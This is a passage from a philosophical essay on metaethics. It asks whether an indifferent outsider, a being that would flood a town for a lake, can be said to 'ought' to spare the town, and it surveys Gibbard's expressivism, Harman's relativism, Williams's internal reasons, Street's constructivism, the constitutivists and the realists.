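People can disagree over plans because they can accept or reject them, whereas we aren't disagreeing if you have a headache and I don't. Suppose you plan tonight to catch the eight o'clock flight tomorrow, but when the alarm rings at six, you reject the plan and turn off the alarm. You then disagree with what you thought the night before. Gibbard thinks that people can disagree with one another in the same way, by having incompatible plans for the same situation. He calls this disagreement in plan. Once Caesar has decided to go, he and Brutus disagree about what to do if one is Caesar that morning, although Brutus deliberately keeps this to himself.

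Plans also have to be consistent in a way that feelings don't. Joe may have mixed feelings about courting Cunégonde, and there needn't be anything wrong with him, but he can't sensibly plan both to court her and not to court her. This helps Gibbard explain how normative judgments can contradict each other. The emotivists lacked such an explanation, since one person can both like and dislike the same thing. It also improves on his practical answer of 1990, that people whose normative claims conflict risk losing their place in the conversation, because a speaker whom nobody hears still has to make consistent plans.

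A planner has an obvious reason to keep the plans for her own life consistent. If she plans to be in California today and also on top of Mount Kenya, at least one of her plans will fail. But she will never be Caesar, so her plans for being Caesar can't fail in this way, even if they are inconsistent. Gibbard answers that two inconsistent plans can't both be part of a hyperplan, his term for a complete contingency plan for living, and that judgements get their content from what they are consistent with and what they rule out. If she plans both to go and to stay at home if she is Caesar, she has ruled out everything Caesar could do, so she hasn't answered the question of what to do in his situation. This explains what is wrong with her plans, though it won't worry someone who has no interest in that question.

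By the end of *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard thinks that disagreement requires more than incompatible plans. If you like vanilla and I don't, we treat this as a difference in taste, and people could treat their differences over how to live the same way. He argues that people should treat these differences as disagreements instead. To do so, I have to grant that your judgement doesn't count for less merely because it is yours and not mine. If I think you are a bad judge, I need some other explanation.

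Hera and Zeus can each explain why the other is mistaken. She thinks his excessive love of glory blinds him to what is worth having, while he thinks she reasons badly about what to do. Neither can persuade the other by argument, and Gibbard still counts them as disagreeing. Schroeter and Schroeter reply that such explanations are too easy to produce. They have a point, since Hera calls his love of glory excessive only because she already thinks pleasure is what matters.

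### What this means for outsiders

When the speaker on the hillside judges that the being ought not to flood the town, she plans to leave the river alone if she is in the being's situation. That situation includes its wish for a lake and its indifference to the townspeople, so she plans to spare them even if she is indifferent to them. The being doesn't have to share her norms, because she isn't working out what follows from its norms. It doesn't need any norms, because even if it has never judged that anyone ought to do anything, it still has a choice of where to build, and she can plan for that choice.

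The being may itself plan to flood the valley. If so, she disagrees with it in plan, whether or not they ever communicate. The being may regard the difference as merely one of taste, but she can still regard it as a disagreement.

The account doesn't imply that the being will care, because her plan is a fact about her own mind and needn't correspond to anything that moves the being. The account also doesn't give her an argument that the being would have to accept, as the quarrel between Hera and Zeus illustrates. Even a complete and consistent set of plans may include flooding towns. Gibbard says his theory leaves room for any coherent answer to questions about right and wrong, so a second watcher could fully understand "ought" and still think the being ought to go ahead. To oppose him, the speaker has to argue about drowning people rather than about what the word means.

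To make her judgement, she must also be able to plan for the being's situation. Ridge, in *Expressivism and Collectives*, points out that, on Gibbard's account, someone who judges that the United States ought not to have invaded Iraq is planning what to do in the circumstances of the United States. This leaves open whether anyone can plan for being a state, a machine, or even Caesar.

### Is this still different from realism?

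Philip Pettit, in *On Thinking How to Live: A Cognitivist View* (2006), offers a cognitivist reading of Gibbard's story about planning. A cognitivist can agree that creatures who make and discuss plans will come to use a word like "ought", but hold that the judgements they express with it are beliefs about what is to be done. The speaker's plan for the being's case would then follow from her belief that it ought to spare the town.

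Ties seem to favour the cognitivist. Suppose two roads home are equally good and I decide to take the left one. I plan to go left but don't think that I ought to, so I have the plan without the judgement. A realist may say that we can explain "ought" and planning only after we recognise that both roads have the property of being okay.

Gibbard replies by dividing decisions into two stages. A person first forms preferences and then, if several options come out equally good, simply picks one. Normative judgement belongs to the first stage. Thinking it okay to go left means ruling out preferring any alternative, and a person ought to go left if going left is okay and not going left isn't. He adds that anyone who begins with the property of being okay still has to say what "okay" means. He thinks it better to begin with preferring and deciding, which everyone understands. That is a good reason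 to prefer his order of explanation, but it doesn't refute Pettit, who can use the same facts about planning to explain how people came to have the beliefs.

In 2003 Gibbard moved towards realism. He argued that a plan has to distinguish situations by features that a planner could notice, because nobody can plan to treat two situations differently if they seem exactly alike. All the acts that a consistent and fully decided planner would choose must therefore share some natural property, even if stating it would take an endless list. He concluded that "the thing to do" picks out a natural property, as "water" picks out H2O. He thought it was up to people who study how to live to find out which property it is, just as chemists had to find out what water is.

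Schroeter and Schroeter deny that this makes Gibbard a realist. Realists hold that all competent speakers pick out the same property, however much their plans differ. Andy, whose only aim is to clasp hands as often as possible, and Greta, whose only aim is to count blades of grass, both use the word "zing" to voice their plans. Chemists can tell us what "water" picks out because people use it for the stuff in lakes and rivers. But nothing about Andy's use of "zing" connects it with what Greta means, or with human flourishing, so it seems to pick out only hand-clasping. The Schroeters say that Andy and Greta have conflicting plans but no common subject to disagree about.

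Gibbard can say, as someone who makes plans himself, that Andy is wrong about what to do. The Schroeters reply that this is one more participant's opinion, not a neutral explanation of how Andy and Greta come to be talking about the same thing. I think they are right, but an expressivist doesn't need such an explanation. If they have shown that Gibbard isn't a realist, they have also answered the worry that his view is no longer distinct from realism. The speaker in the valley can still plan for the being's case even if no property links her word to any of the being's words. But she and the being may not disagree in the full sense that realists have in mind.

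The worry about distinctness comes partly from minimalism about truth, the view that "It is true that the being ought to stop" means no more than "The being ought to stop". An expressivist who accepts minimalism can repeat nearly everything a realist says. McPherson (2022), in *Expressivism without Minimalism*, argues that expressivists would lose less by giving up minimalism than most people suppose. They could then state the difference plainly, by denying that normative judgements are true in the sense in which ordinary beliefs are.

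Charlow (2022), in *Metasemantic Quandaries*, has the opposite worry, that some of Gibbard's optional commitments make his view hard to distinguish from a sophisticated subjectivism, on which "ought" is about the speaker's own plans. A speaker can test whether her "ought" works that way by asking what to do if she ever wants a lake so badly that she plans to drown a town for it. If her "ought" were about whatever she plans at the time, she would have to say that she ought to drown the town then. But she can plan now to leave the river alone even in that case.

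## Harman and Williams: no "ought" without reasons the agent already has

On Gibbard's accounts, the speaker in the valley needs only her own norms or plans to judge that the being ought not to flood the town. Gilbert Harman thinks that the moral "ought" also depends on the being. He imagines almost the same case in his 1975 paper, *Moral Relativism Defended*. Intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth with no concern for human life or happiness, and the fact that an action would injure us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks we would fight these beings and regard them as terrible enemies, but he finds it odd to say that they ought not to injure us or that it would be wrong of them to attack.

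### Inner judgements

Harman calls the judgement he finds odd an inner judgement. We make one when we say that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of him to do it. According to Harman, an inner judgement implies that the agent has reasons to comply, and the speaker endorses those reasons and assumes that her audience does too. Calling someone evil, a savage or an enemy does not imply that he has such reasons. If I say that a man was evil to do what he did, I suggest that the considerations that would have stopped me were not reasons for him.

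One of Harman's examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who has learned since childhood to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His job is to kill a bank manager named Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we told him that he shouldn't, he would be amused, and only a practical difficulty, such as the risk of getting caught, would give him a reason to stop. Harman thinks we would misuse language if we said that he ought not to kill Ortcutt. In Harman's view, we can still say that he is a criminal, that the police should hunt him down, and even that his act was wrong, but not that it was wrong *of him*.

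Harman also thinks it sounds "too weak" to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews. He argues that the scale of the crime doesn't explain this, because Stalin also had millions of people killed. An admirer might picture Stalin as having foreseen the deaths, dreaded them, and gone ahead in anguish because he expected the alternative to be even worse. It isn't odd to say that this Stalin ought not to have done it. Harman concludes that Hitler's case sounds odd because Hitler seems to have been beyond the reach of the considerations we would appeal to. But the admirer's Stalin is also much less wicked than Hitler, and the milder "ought not" may suit him for that reason alone.

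### The argument

Harman's case against applying the moral "ought" to the being in the valley comes to this:

1. If an agent morally ought to do something, the agent has a reason to do it.
2. An agent has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning could lead the agent to do it from goals, desires or intentions that the agent already has.
3. No sound reasoning could lead the being to spare the town from the goals, desires or intentions that it already has.
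4. So the being has no reason to spare the town.
5. So it is not true that the being morally ought to spare the town.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that the being ought to spare the town has to reject a premise.

Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, defends the link between "ought" and reasons by comparing morality with law. A law applies to everyone in a certain area who meets its conditions, whether or not they have any reason to obey it. Suppose a law requires you to do something, but you face no penalty for ignoring it and have no moral reason to comply. Harman would say that you have a legal obligation to do it, but not that you legally *ought* to, because we use "ought" to talk about reasons. Foot's club secretary is a counterexample if Foot is right that the secretary's "should" still applies to the member who is resigning.

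William Frankena thought that arguments like Harman's exploit an ambiguity in "reason", which can mean something capable of motivating an agent or something that justifies thinking that the agent ought to act. The being could have a reason of the second kind without having one of the first. Harman replies that nobody has given evidence for the ambiguity, and that the second definition is circular. To think that one ought to do something is to think that one has reasons to do it, and if these are only reasons to think that one ought to do it, the definition explains nothing. This is a fair objection to Frankena's definition, but it doesn't apply to philosophers who treat "counts in favour of" as basic and don't define it in terms of "ought".

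Harman acknowledged in 1975 that he was assuming reasons depend on what the agent already wants or intends. He set aside Kant's view that reason can motivate people by itself and left the full discussion for another occasion.

### Morality as an agreement in intentions

Harman adds a hypothesis about where the relevant motives come from. He thinks morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement, meaning that each intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. Because agreeing in this sense is intending, Harman doesn't have to explain why people who have agreed are motivated to comply.

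Harman writes the moral "ought" as a four-place relation, "Ought (A, D, C, M)". It means roughly that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and considerations C, D is the course of action for A that the best reasons support. We rarely mention M, because we usually have in mind attitudes that we share with the agent and our listeners. But we sometimes make it explicit, as when a spy tells a friend who has found him out, "As a citizen, you ought to turn me in, but I hope you won't."

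Harman's main evidence for the agreement is that most people consider it worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. They think a doctor should help as many patients as possible, but mustn't cut up one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Harman explains this as the result of a bargain. Everyone gains from a rule against harming one another, but the rich and strong would lose from a demanding rule of mutual aid, so the parties settle for a weaker rule of aid.

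In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Loren Lomasky borrows an objection from Christopher New. A strong but poor man has little to fear from a weak but rich one and could take everything the rich man has, so the strong man gains nothing from a rule against harm. A follower of Hobbes could answer that even a strong man is vulnerable when he sleeps. That answer may work for human beings, but it gives invulnerable invaders no reason to join the bargain.

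People who don't share the intentions are outside the agreement, and in extreme cases Harman calls them outlaws or enemies. The agreement may itself include rules about outlaws and enemies, so members aren't necessarily free to treat them however they like. It can also come to protect creatures who never took part. Harman thinks people object to cruelty to animals because it seems arbitrary to avoid cruelty only to humans. He thinks the same pressure for coherence helped change how people regarded foreigners, and that slaves, unlike animals, could add to that pressure by threatening to rebel.

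On this view, someone can be more or less of an outsider. Harman describes two societies with hereditary slavery. In one, the slave owners accept other principles that count against slavery, though a myth that slaves are less than human may keep them from noticing. We can tell these owners they ought to free their slaves. In the other society, nothing the owners accept counts against slavery. Harman says we can call that society unjust and say that slavery ought not to exist there, but not that it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves. Many people will think this a good reason to reject his theory. Harman doubts that there could be many societies of the second kind, because it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slaves.

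The numbered premises in the argument about the being require only that the being's reasons depend on its motives. An agreement is one possible source of those reasons, but the argument doesn't require one.

### The invulnerable Martians

It is hard to find out whether people share Harman's view just by asking them. *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* suggests a test based on his class discussions. Harman asks a student to suppose that Martians land on Earth and that no weapon can hurt them. The Martians don't care about human beings at all and have no reason to refrain from harming humans. He then asks whether it might still be true that they morally ought to refrain. Their invulnerability matters because fear of retaliation would give them a reason to refrain.

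Harman describes three ways the conversation can go. One student says at once that it wouldn't be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Another says that it would be wrong and that the Martians have a moral reason not to do it. When Harman reminds him that they are supposed to have no reason whatsoever, he concludes that it wouldn't be wrong after all. A third student gives the same initial answer as the second but doesn't change her mind. She thought Harman meant that the Martians had no self-interested reason, and she doesn't see how they could lack a moral one.

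Harman takes the first answer as strong evidence that the student is a relativist and the third as strong evidence that the student isn't. He is inclined to think that only a relativist would give way.

I doubt that last claim. Someone who thinks that everyone has a reason to avoid wrongdoing can still follow Harman's instruction to suppose that the Martians have no reasons. Within that supposition, she has to say that they do no wrong. She may think the supposition is impossible, but a student might not say so in class. Harman also doesn't describe a student who gives Foot's answer, that the Martians ought to refrain although they have no reason to.

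Harman reports kinds of conversation but doesn't say how often each occurred, so we can't tell which view is common. At most, the answers show whether a student thinks "ought" implies a reason. They can't show whether an agent's reasons depend on its motives, because Harman has already told the students that the Martians have no reasons.

### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams supplies the argument Harman postponed. In *Internal and external reasons*, he distinguishes two ways to understand the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is false if the act would serve none of the person's motives, while on the external interpretation it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams thinks such claims are only ever true on the internal interpretation. In his later formulation, a person has a reason to do something only if there is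 a sound deliberative route to doing it from her existing motivations.

On Williams's view, wanting to do something doesn't always give a person a reason to do it. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, and the bottle he thinks is gin contains petrol. He wants to mix the contents with tonic and drink it, but Williams says he has no reason to, because his desire depends on a false belief. A person can also have a reason without knowing it.

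Williams also understands deliberation broadly. It includes working out how to fit several aims together, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and settling what would make for an entertaining evening. It also includes imagining what something would really be like, which can create or remove a desire. Deliberation starts from the agent's motivations, which include desires, loyalties, emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things, and which needn't be selfish.

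Williams takes his example of an external claim from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. His family wouldn't withdraw their claim on learning this, and Williams asks what they could mean by it.

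Williams begins with the idea that if something is a reason for action, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help explain the action. But the family's claim is supposed to be true even if Owen has no motive to enlist, so its truth alone could never explain his enlisting. Coming to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist might explain it, but that belief would give Owen a new motive, and so an internal reason.

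So the family have to explain how Owen could come to believe he has a reason to enlist. Bullying him into believing it wouldn't be enough, because they think he would be seeing the matter correctly. Williams takes them to mean that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would become motivated to enlist, whatever his original motives. But if rational deliberation could lead him there from his present motives, he already has an internal reason, and if it couldn't, he has nothing to deliberate from. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts Williams's position with Kant's view that knowing an act to be right gives a person a reason to do it, without help from desire.

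If Williams is right, Harman can argue without appealing to agreements that the being has no reason to spare the town. Even if the being belongs to a moral community of its own, whether it has such a reason depends only on whether sound deliberation from what it cares about could lead it to spare the town.

This support is limited in two ways. First, Williams explicitly doesn't assume that "there is a reason for A to" and "A ought to" are equivalent, so Harman still has to defend the link between them. Second, Williams warns that we should seldom expect to know that an agent has no internal reason, even when a man insists that he has no interest in his health and won't take his medicine. The being might change its mind if it vividly imagined what drowning was like. Harman's argument needs an outsider that would remain indifferent after learning all the facts and using its imagination as well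 as it could, and someone watching from a hillside couldn't know that the being is like this.

### Talking to the gangster and talking about him

Lomasky thinks Harman has confused a pointless remark with a defective one. It makes no sense to tell a car that it ought not to have run over a pedestrian, because a car can't understand or respond to any reason. Lomasky thinks the same is true of a man whose brain damage prevents him from understanding that he is frightening a child. But the gangster understands what we are telling him and rejects it. We don't usually criticise people who won't listen, which explains why it seems odd to tell him that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, but this oddness doesn't show that the claim is untrue.

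Lomasky supports this by supposing that I say to the gangster, "We all have our jobs to do, so you ought to go and get it over with." The gangster would understand me and agree, and my encouragement might even motivate him. If it makes sense to tell him that he ought to kill Ortcutt, it should also make sense to deny it. Harman could reply that the two remarks refer to different moralities, the gangster's and ours, and that the oddity arises only when we judge him by ours. Lomasky would call that begging the question, because the oddity of such remarks was supposed to be Harman's evidence for relativism. Lomasky is right, but the reply at least shows that Harman's position is consistent.

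The other argument is harder to answer. Suppose a Kantian is horrified by murder but thinks people must keep their promises. He knows the gangster has promised to kill Ortcutt, and he asks me what the gangster ought to do. If I say, "He ought not to kill Ortcutt," I have answered the question, and it doesn't matter that the gangster won't listen, because I'm not talking to him. Harman might say I only mean that the killing ought not to happen. But the Kantian already thinks the killing would be terrible. He wants to know whether the promise settles what the gangster should do. The speaker in the valley may be answering a similar question from a neighbour, so her remark needn't be pointless just because the being can't hear it.

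Lomasky also thinks the enormity of Hitler's crimes is enough to explain why "ought not" sounds too weak. If a friend ran over a pedestrian and I calmly remarked that it was wrong, my tone would be ludicrous, but the remark would still be true.

### Blame and conversion

Another reply is that there is indeed something wrong with judging an agent who can't be motivated by our reasons, but the problem concerns blame. *A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman’s Case for Appraiser Relativism* makes this point about Harman's Hitler and Stalin. If Stalin could feel remorse and Hitler couldn't, it seems to follow that we can't rightly blame someone for doing something he had no psychological reason not to do. This is itself a moral principle that applies to everyone, and it leaves open whether the act was wrong.

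Gibbard's 1990 analysis allows this reply. On that analysis, an act is wrong if the agent would be to blame for it supposing he was responsible, so the being could do wrong without being to blame. But the reply fits some of Harman's examples badly. People blame Hitler, and they don't usually think that a killer's complete indifference to his victims excuses him. The reply works better for the man with brain damage than for the gangster.

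Wang Huaping (2024) replies to Williams directly in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), arguing that people can come to recognise a reason through conversion as well as deliberation. Wang considers conversion a different psychological process. Afterwards, a person may believe that some valuable feature of the world gives him a reason to act, and this belief can motivate him independently of his earlier desires. If Wang is right, Owen might come to see a reason that no deliberation from his old motives could have revealed.

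Conversions do happen, but people can also be converted to cruelty. Wang needs a way to tell a conversion that reveals a reason from one that merely produces a new motive. Williams asked Owen's family for the same thing. A realist, who thinks there are facts about reasons that don't depend on what anyone wants, can say that the right conversions lead people to recognise those facts. This answer assumes that external reasons exist, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that they do.

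### Where Harman and Gibbard part

Harman and Gibbard both connect moral judgement with intentions or plans, and both think that a speaker endorses something when she says what someone ought to do. They disagree about whose attitudes are required. For Harman, an inner judgement requires attitudes that the speaker shares with her listeners and with the agent, and the agent must have reasons that come from those attitudes. Gibbard requires only that the speaker accept the norms or have the plan.

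Harman recognised in 1978 that a theory like Gibbard's could have this result. He wrote that an emotivist can suppose that the principles he accepts apply to everyone, but Harman's own relativist can't. If an act would be wrong for her, she can't infer that it would be wrong for anyone in her situation, since other people may not accept the relevant part of her morality. She accepts only the reverse inference, that whatever is wrong for someone else would be wrong for her in a similar situation.

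Gibbard can therefore grant that no deliberation from the being's motives would lead it to spare the town. He can also treat Williams's claim about reasons as a view about how to live. Someone who accepts that claim, and who thinks people ought to do what they have most reason to do, will plan to build the dam if she is in the being's situation with only its motives. The speaker on the hillside plans otherwise, so on Gibbard's account the two disagree about what to do if one is the being. Harman would object, since he presented his relativism as a thesis about the logical form of moral judgements and not as advice. But the speaker understands what the being wants and still rejects the plan to build.

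## Constructivists, constitutivists and realists: where an outsider's reasons could come from

Harman thinks the being in the valley has a reason to spare the town only if something it already cares about gives it one, and he traces moral reasons to an agreement that the being never joined. Other philosophers think an agent can have reasons without joining any agreement. Some derive these reasons from the agent's own values, others from what it is to act at all, and others from facts that hold regardless of what anyone values.

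### Street: reasons from the agent's own values

The philosopher Sharon Street defends what she calls Humean constructivism, the view that things are valuable because creatures value them, not the other way round. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) explains constructivism in terms of the practical standpoint, which is roughly everything an agent values. As Schwartz and Velasco (2019) summarise her idea, a normative claim is true if it follows from that standpoint. Ordinary facts also matter, because they determine what would serve the agent's values.

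*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) discusses one of Street's examples. One simple organism values only its own survival, another values only its own death, and each comes across a poisonous plant. The first has a reason not to eat the plant and the second has a reason to eat it, even if neither knows that the plant is poisonous. Street doesn't think valuing death is a mistake, because the organism has no other values by which to criticise that one and she recognises no standard outside its standpoint.

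An agent with several values can also go wrong by holding one that conflicts with the rest. Suppose the being in the valley wants a lake but cares more about the ancient trees on the valley floor, which the water would kill. Street would say that it has most reason to leave the river alone, because she thinks we should start from the values an agent holds most strongly. Greif objects that this rule is itself a normative assumption, and Street wanted a theory without any. Suppose Joe cares more about his health than about smoking, but concludes from his love of smoking that his health can look after itself. He reasons badly, but he is still valuing something, so the rule isn't part of what valuing is. This is a good objection, and Street's theory may not settle what a conflicted outsider has reason to do, though it has no such difficulty with an outsider that wants only one thing.

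For anything to follow from a standpoint, valuing has to involve more than being drawn to something. Suppose Joe says that he absolutely must get home before midnight, knows that the last train is the only way, and thinks he has no reason to catch it. Street would say that Joe doesn't really judge that he must get home, just as a person with no children isn't a parent, rather than that he has broken a rule he ought to follow. Someone who values an end must take himself to have reason to adopt the necessary means, and he can't think both that he has a reason to do something and that he has none.

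In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) distinguishes this kind of judgement from simpler states. A bird may feel some pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee that has just been groomed may experience this as calling for a favour in return. Street thinks of both as early forms of evaluative judgement. A creature capable of full evaluative judgement can judge in language that one thing counts in favour of another, and can question that judgement. A Venus flytrap responds to an insect by closing on it, but presumably nothing strikes it as called for. It is less clear whether the bird's pull is enough to give it reasons on Street's theory, since a bird can hardly contradict itself.

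The being from another planet would easily qualify. If it values having a lake, it has reasons to choose a good site and strong materials, even if it has never met another creature. It might have needed others to teach it a language in which to make judgements, but neither they nor we would have to share its values.

Street accepts that an agent who started out with radically different values would have radically different reasons, and she doesn't expect all agents to converge on one morality. If nothing the being values counts against drowning the townspeople, then on her theory it has no reason to spare them. This is close to Williams's view that reasons depend on existing motives, and Greif argues that the theory amounts to a kind of relativism. Street's theory also allows the speaker on the hillside to be mistaken in a way that Gibbard's account doesn't. If the speaker tells her neighbour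 that the being has a reason to stop, Street would say that she is making a claim about what follows from the being's values, and that claim may be false.

### Velleman and Korsgaard: standards built into acting

Constitutivists think that some standards bind every agent because meeting them is part of acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, they begin by asking what distinguishes action from mere behaviour. They then argue that reasons must take a certain form for anything to count as action. Street uses a modest version of this strategy when she says that anyone who values an end must see reason to take the means, but constitutivists hope to use it to establish more than that.

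Velleman, in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, derives reasons for action from an aim that he thinks all action shares. His model is belief, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Belief aims at truth. If I picture a tiger in the garden without caring whether there is one, I am imagining a tiger, not believing in it.
2. So anything that bears on whether a belief is true is a reason for or against holding it, and this goes for everyone who has beliefs.
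3. Action also has an aim, which determines what counts as success in acting as such. Velleman takes this aim to be self-understanding: an agent tries to do what will make sense to it, given what it knows about itself.
4. So a consideration is a reason for acting if it bears on that aim, and a creature acts for a reason when it responds to such considerations in pursuit of the aim.
5. A creature without the aim wouldn't be acting. So every agent has reasons of this kind, whatever else it wants.

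The most obvious objection is to the claim about self-understanding, since many people seem to act without any interest in understanding themselves. Velleman could answer that the aim needn't be conscious. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, notes that Velleman for some time described the aim as working below the level of the person.

Even if Velleman is right about the aim, it gives the being in the valley little reason to stop. The being knows it wants a lake and cares nothing for people, so building the dam makes sense to it. Clark describes Velleman's strategy as first explaining how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality, but an agent could have objective reasons that do little to support morality. In a later book, *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman argues that moral norms can rest on nothing deeper than a community's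 mores, so an act is wrong for the members of that community. On his view, then, an agent outside any community can have reasons but isn't subject to moral norms.

Christine Korsgaard, an American Kantian philosopher, tries to derive morality itself. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from the fact that a reflective agent can step back from any impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, the agent needs a reason, and it finds its reasons in some conception of who it is, such as a parent or an engineer. It could give up any one of these identities, but if it gave up all of them it would have no reason to do anything. It needs some such identity because it is reflective, and Korsgaard calls this reflective nature its humanity. She concludes that an agent that values anything must value its own humanity. She adds that reasons are by nature public, meaning that agents can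 share them, so the agent must value humanity in others too.

If this argument works, the being in the valley is committed to valuing the townspeople, because both it and they have "humanity" in Korsgaard's sense, although it isn't human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls Kantian constructivism the most ambitious form of constructivism because it makes moral obligations binding on all rational beings. But the move from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's is hard to defend. The being might agree that its capacity to reflect matters to it and that the townspeople's matters to them, but deny that either fact gives it a reason to move the dam. Korsgaard would reply that a reason which counts only for its owner isn't a reason at all, but egoists deny this. According to Walden, Street denies that the standpoint of normative judgement as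 such entails any substantive moral conclusion.

### Enoch's shmagent

David Enoch raises an objection that applies even if Korsgaard's derivation is valid. Someone who moves chess pieces around without trying to checkmate anyone isn't playing chess, but she may not mind. To show that she should follow the rules, we would have to give her a reason to play, and the rules can't provide one. Enoch thinks agency is similar. He imagines a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist considers essential to agency. If we tell the shmagent that it isn't really acting, it replies that we may classify its movements as we like and that it is "perfectly happy" with what it does. If it needs a reason to become an agent, that reason must come from something other than the standards of agency, but constitutivists were supposed to have explained where all such reasons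 come from.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Agency covers more, since people who play chess, pay taxes or leave a club are all acting intentionally. We can also stop playing chess while we consider whether it is worth playing, but we can't suspend our agency while we consider whether to be agents, because considering what to do is an exercise of agency. Even a person who contemplates suicide is looking for a good enough reason to stop being an agent, and if she decides to do it, she still has to take the means. So a shmagent that asks for a reason to be an agent is already an agent. Ferrero allows that there could be creatures indifferent to the standards of agency. But if one of them made sounds like the shmagent's speech, there would be no more of a challenge to answer than if a parrot had learned the words.

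Enoch tries another version, in which the shmagent can't leave agency but takes part half-heartedly and under protest. Someone forced to play chess at gunpoint, for example, may make legal moves without trying to win. Ferrero answers that this player is pretending to play, and that pretending is itself an intentional action, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent.

Ferrero is right that nobody can argue with us from outside agency, but this doesn't explain why the standards of agency have authority over agents. Being unable to stop humming doesn't give a man a reason to hum well. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) similarly questions whether these standards have authority because agency is inescapable, though it also argues that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* defends constitutivism differently, arguing that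 the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. That seems correct as far as it goes, since parents have reasons to feed their children whether or not they had any reason to become parents.

The being in the valley poses a more awkward problem, because it isn't an extreme shmagent. It compares sites and fetches stone when it notices that it needs some. Ferrero describes agency broadly, as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons and to give and ask for them, and the being may well have that capacity. But he doesn't try to derive any particular norms from it, and critics of constitutivism have long suspected that such a thin starting point won't yield many. Velleman and Korsgaard need something richer, such as an aim of self-understanding or a commitment to valuing humanity. The more they build into agency, the easier it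 is to imagine a being that lacks some of it but still reasons well about dams. They could insist that such a being doesn't really act, but it could still flood a town. Ferrero allows that an imagined shmagent could cast doubt on a particular account of agency, but not refute constitutivism in general.

Ferrero requires only that an agent have the capacity to give and ask for reasons, and a solitary being can ask itself why it should dam the gorge and consider its own answer. Constitutivists require an agent to be able to reflect on what to do, but they don't require it to share norms with anyone.

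### Realism: reasons whatever anyone values

Robust realists, among them Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and Enoch, think that some facts about reasons hold whatever anyone values. They accept that an agent's attitudes matter. In Street's example, they agree that Hitler wouldn't have been morally depraved if he had valued peace and human rights, but hold that, given what he did value, he was depraved regardless of what he or anyone else thought about it. Most also think that such facts cause nothing and are irreducibly normative, so that no description of the natural world could state them.

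Scanlon makes the idea less mysterious by treating "is a reason for" as a relation. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), he writes R(p, x, c, a), meaning that the fact p is a reason for agent x, in circumstances c, to do a. In the valley example, p could be the fact that the dam would drown the townspeople, x the being, and a the act of leaving the river alone. Harman's "ought" was also a four-place relation, but one place was for the agent's motivating attitudes. Scanlon can count the being's tastes among its circumstances when they are relevant, as when it chooses what to eat, and still say that they make no difference to whether the drownings count against the dam.

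Parfit supports realism with examples about pain. He imagines a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't mind any agony he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Offered a choice between agony next Tuesday and a mild ache next Wednesday, he chooses the agony. Most people think he has a reason not to, although nothing he now wants gives him one. The Farnam Street blog article *Does anything matter* reports that Parfit thinks we can see that this is true in the way we see that 1 + 1 = 2. He also thinks we can have reasons to prevent other people's agony. If the man has a reason that he doesn't care about, the being in the valley could have one too.

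Sharon Street defends the man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains one of her ways of understanding him, on which his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets what he arranged. His earlier selves are then effectively at war with his Tuesday self, plotting to make it suffer so that they can be spared. On this reading, he seems less like someone with a strange gap in his concern and more like someone willing to sacrifice another person. But that doesn't make it any easier to believe that he has no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit's example still counts against Street's theory, though a single strong intuition is weak evidence against a general account of reasons.

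Enoch develops a more systematic argument in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). When people deliberate, they experience themselves as trying to find the right answer, not simply picking one. He argues that deliberation makes sense only if there are normative truths to discover, and that we can't avoid deliberating. He concludes that we have the same kind of justification for believing in these truths as physicists have for believing in electrons, which their explanations require. On Gibbard's account, however, a person who wonders what to do is trying to form a plan, and she can take the question seriously and worry about getting it wrong without supposing that there are facts of the kind Enoch has in mind. Enoch and Gibbard agree about what deliberation feels like, so that feeling can't show which of them is right.

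According to a 2018 review of *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), a collection of essays edited by Peter Singer, Parfit also argued that nothing would really matter if expressivism or a naturalistic form of realism were true. An expressivist can answer that "nothing matters" is itself a normative judgement, which she has no reason to accept. Changing her mind about metaethics won't stop the speaker on the hillside from thinking that the drownings matter.

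Realists think an agent must be able to respond to reasons before it can have any, which is why a river has none. The agent doesn't need a community, or even a concern for anyone else. But realists have to say how far the ability must extend. Suppose a being can weigh every kind of consideration except other creatures' suffering, which it cannot see as a reason for anything. A realist who requires an ability to recognise each particular reason would have to say that the suffering gives it no reason. One who requires only a general ability to weigh considerations can say that it has a reason it will never recognise. The general requirement fits better with the view that reasons don't depend on the agent's outlook, but it leaves the being with a reason it cannot use.

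### How could anyone know such facts?

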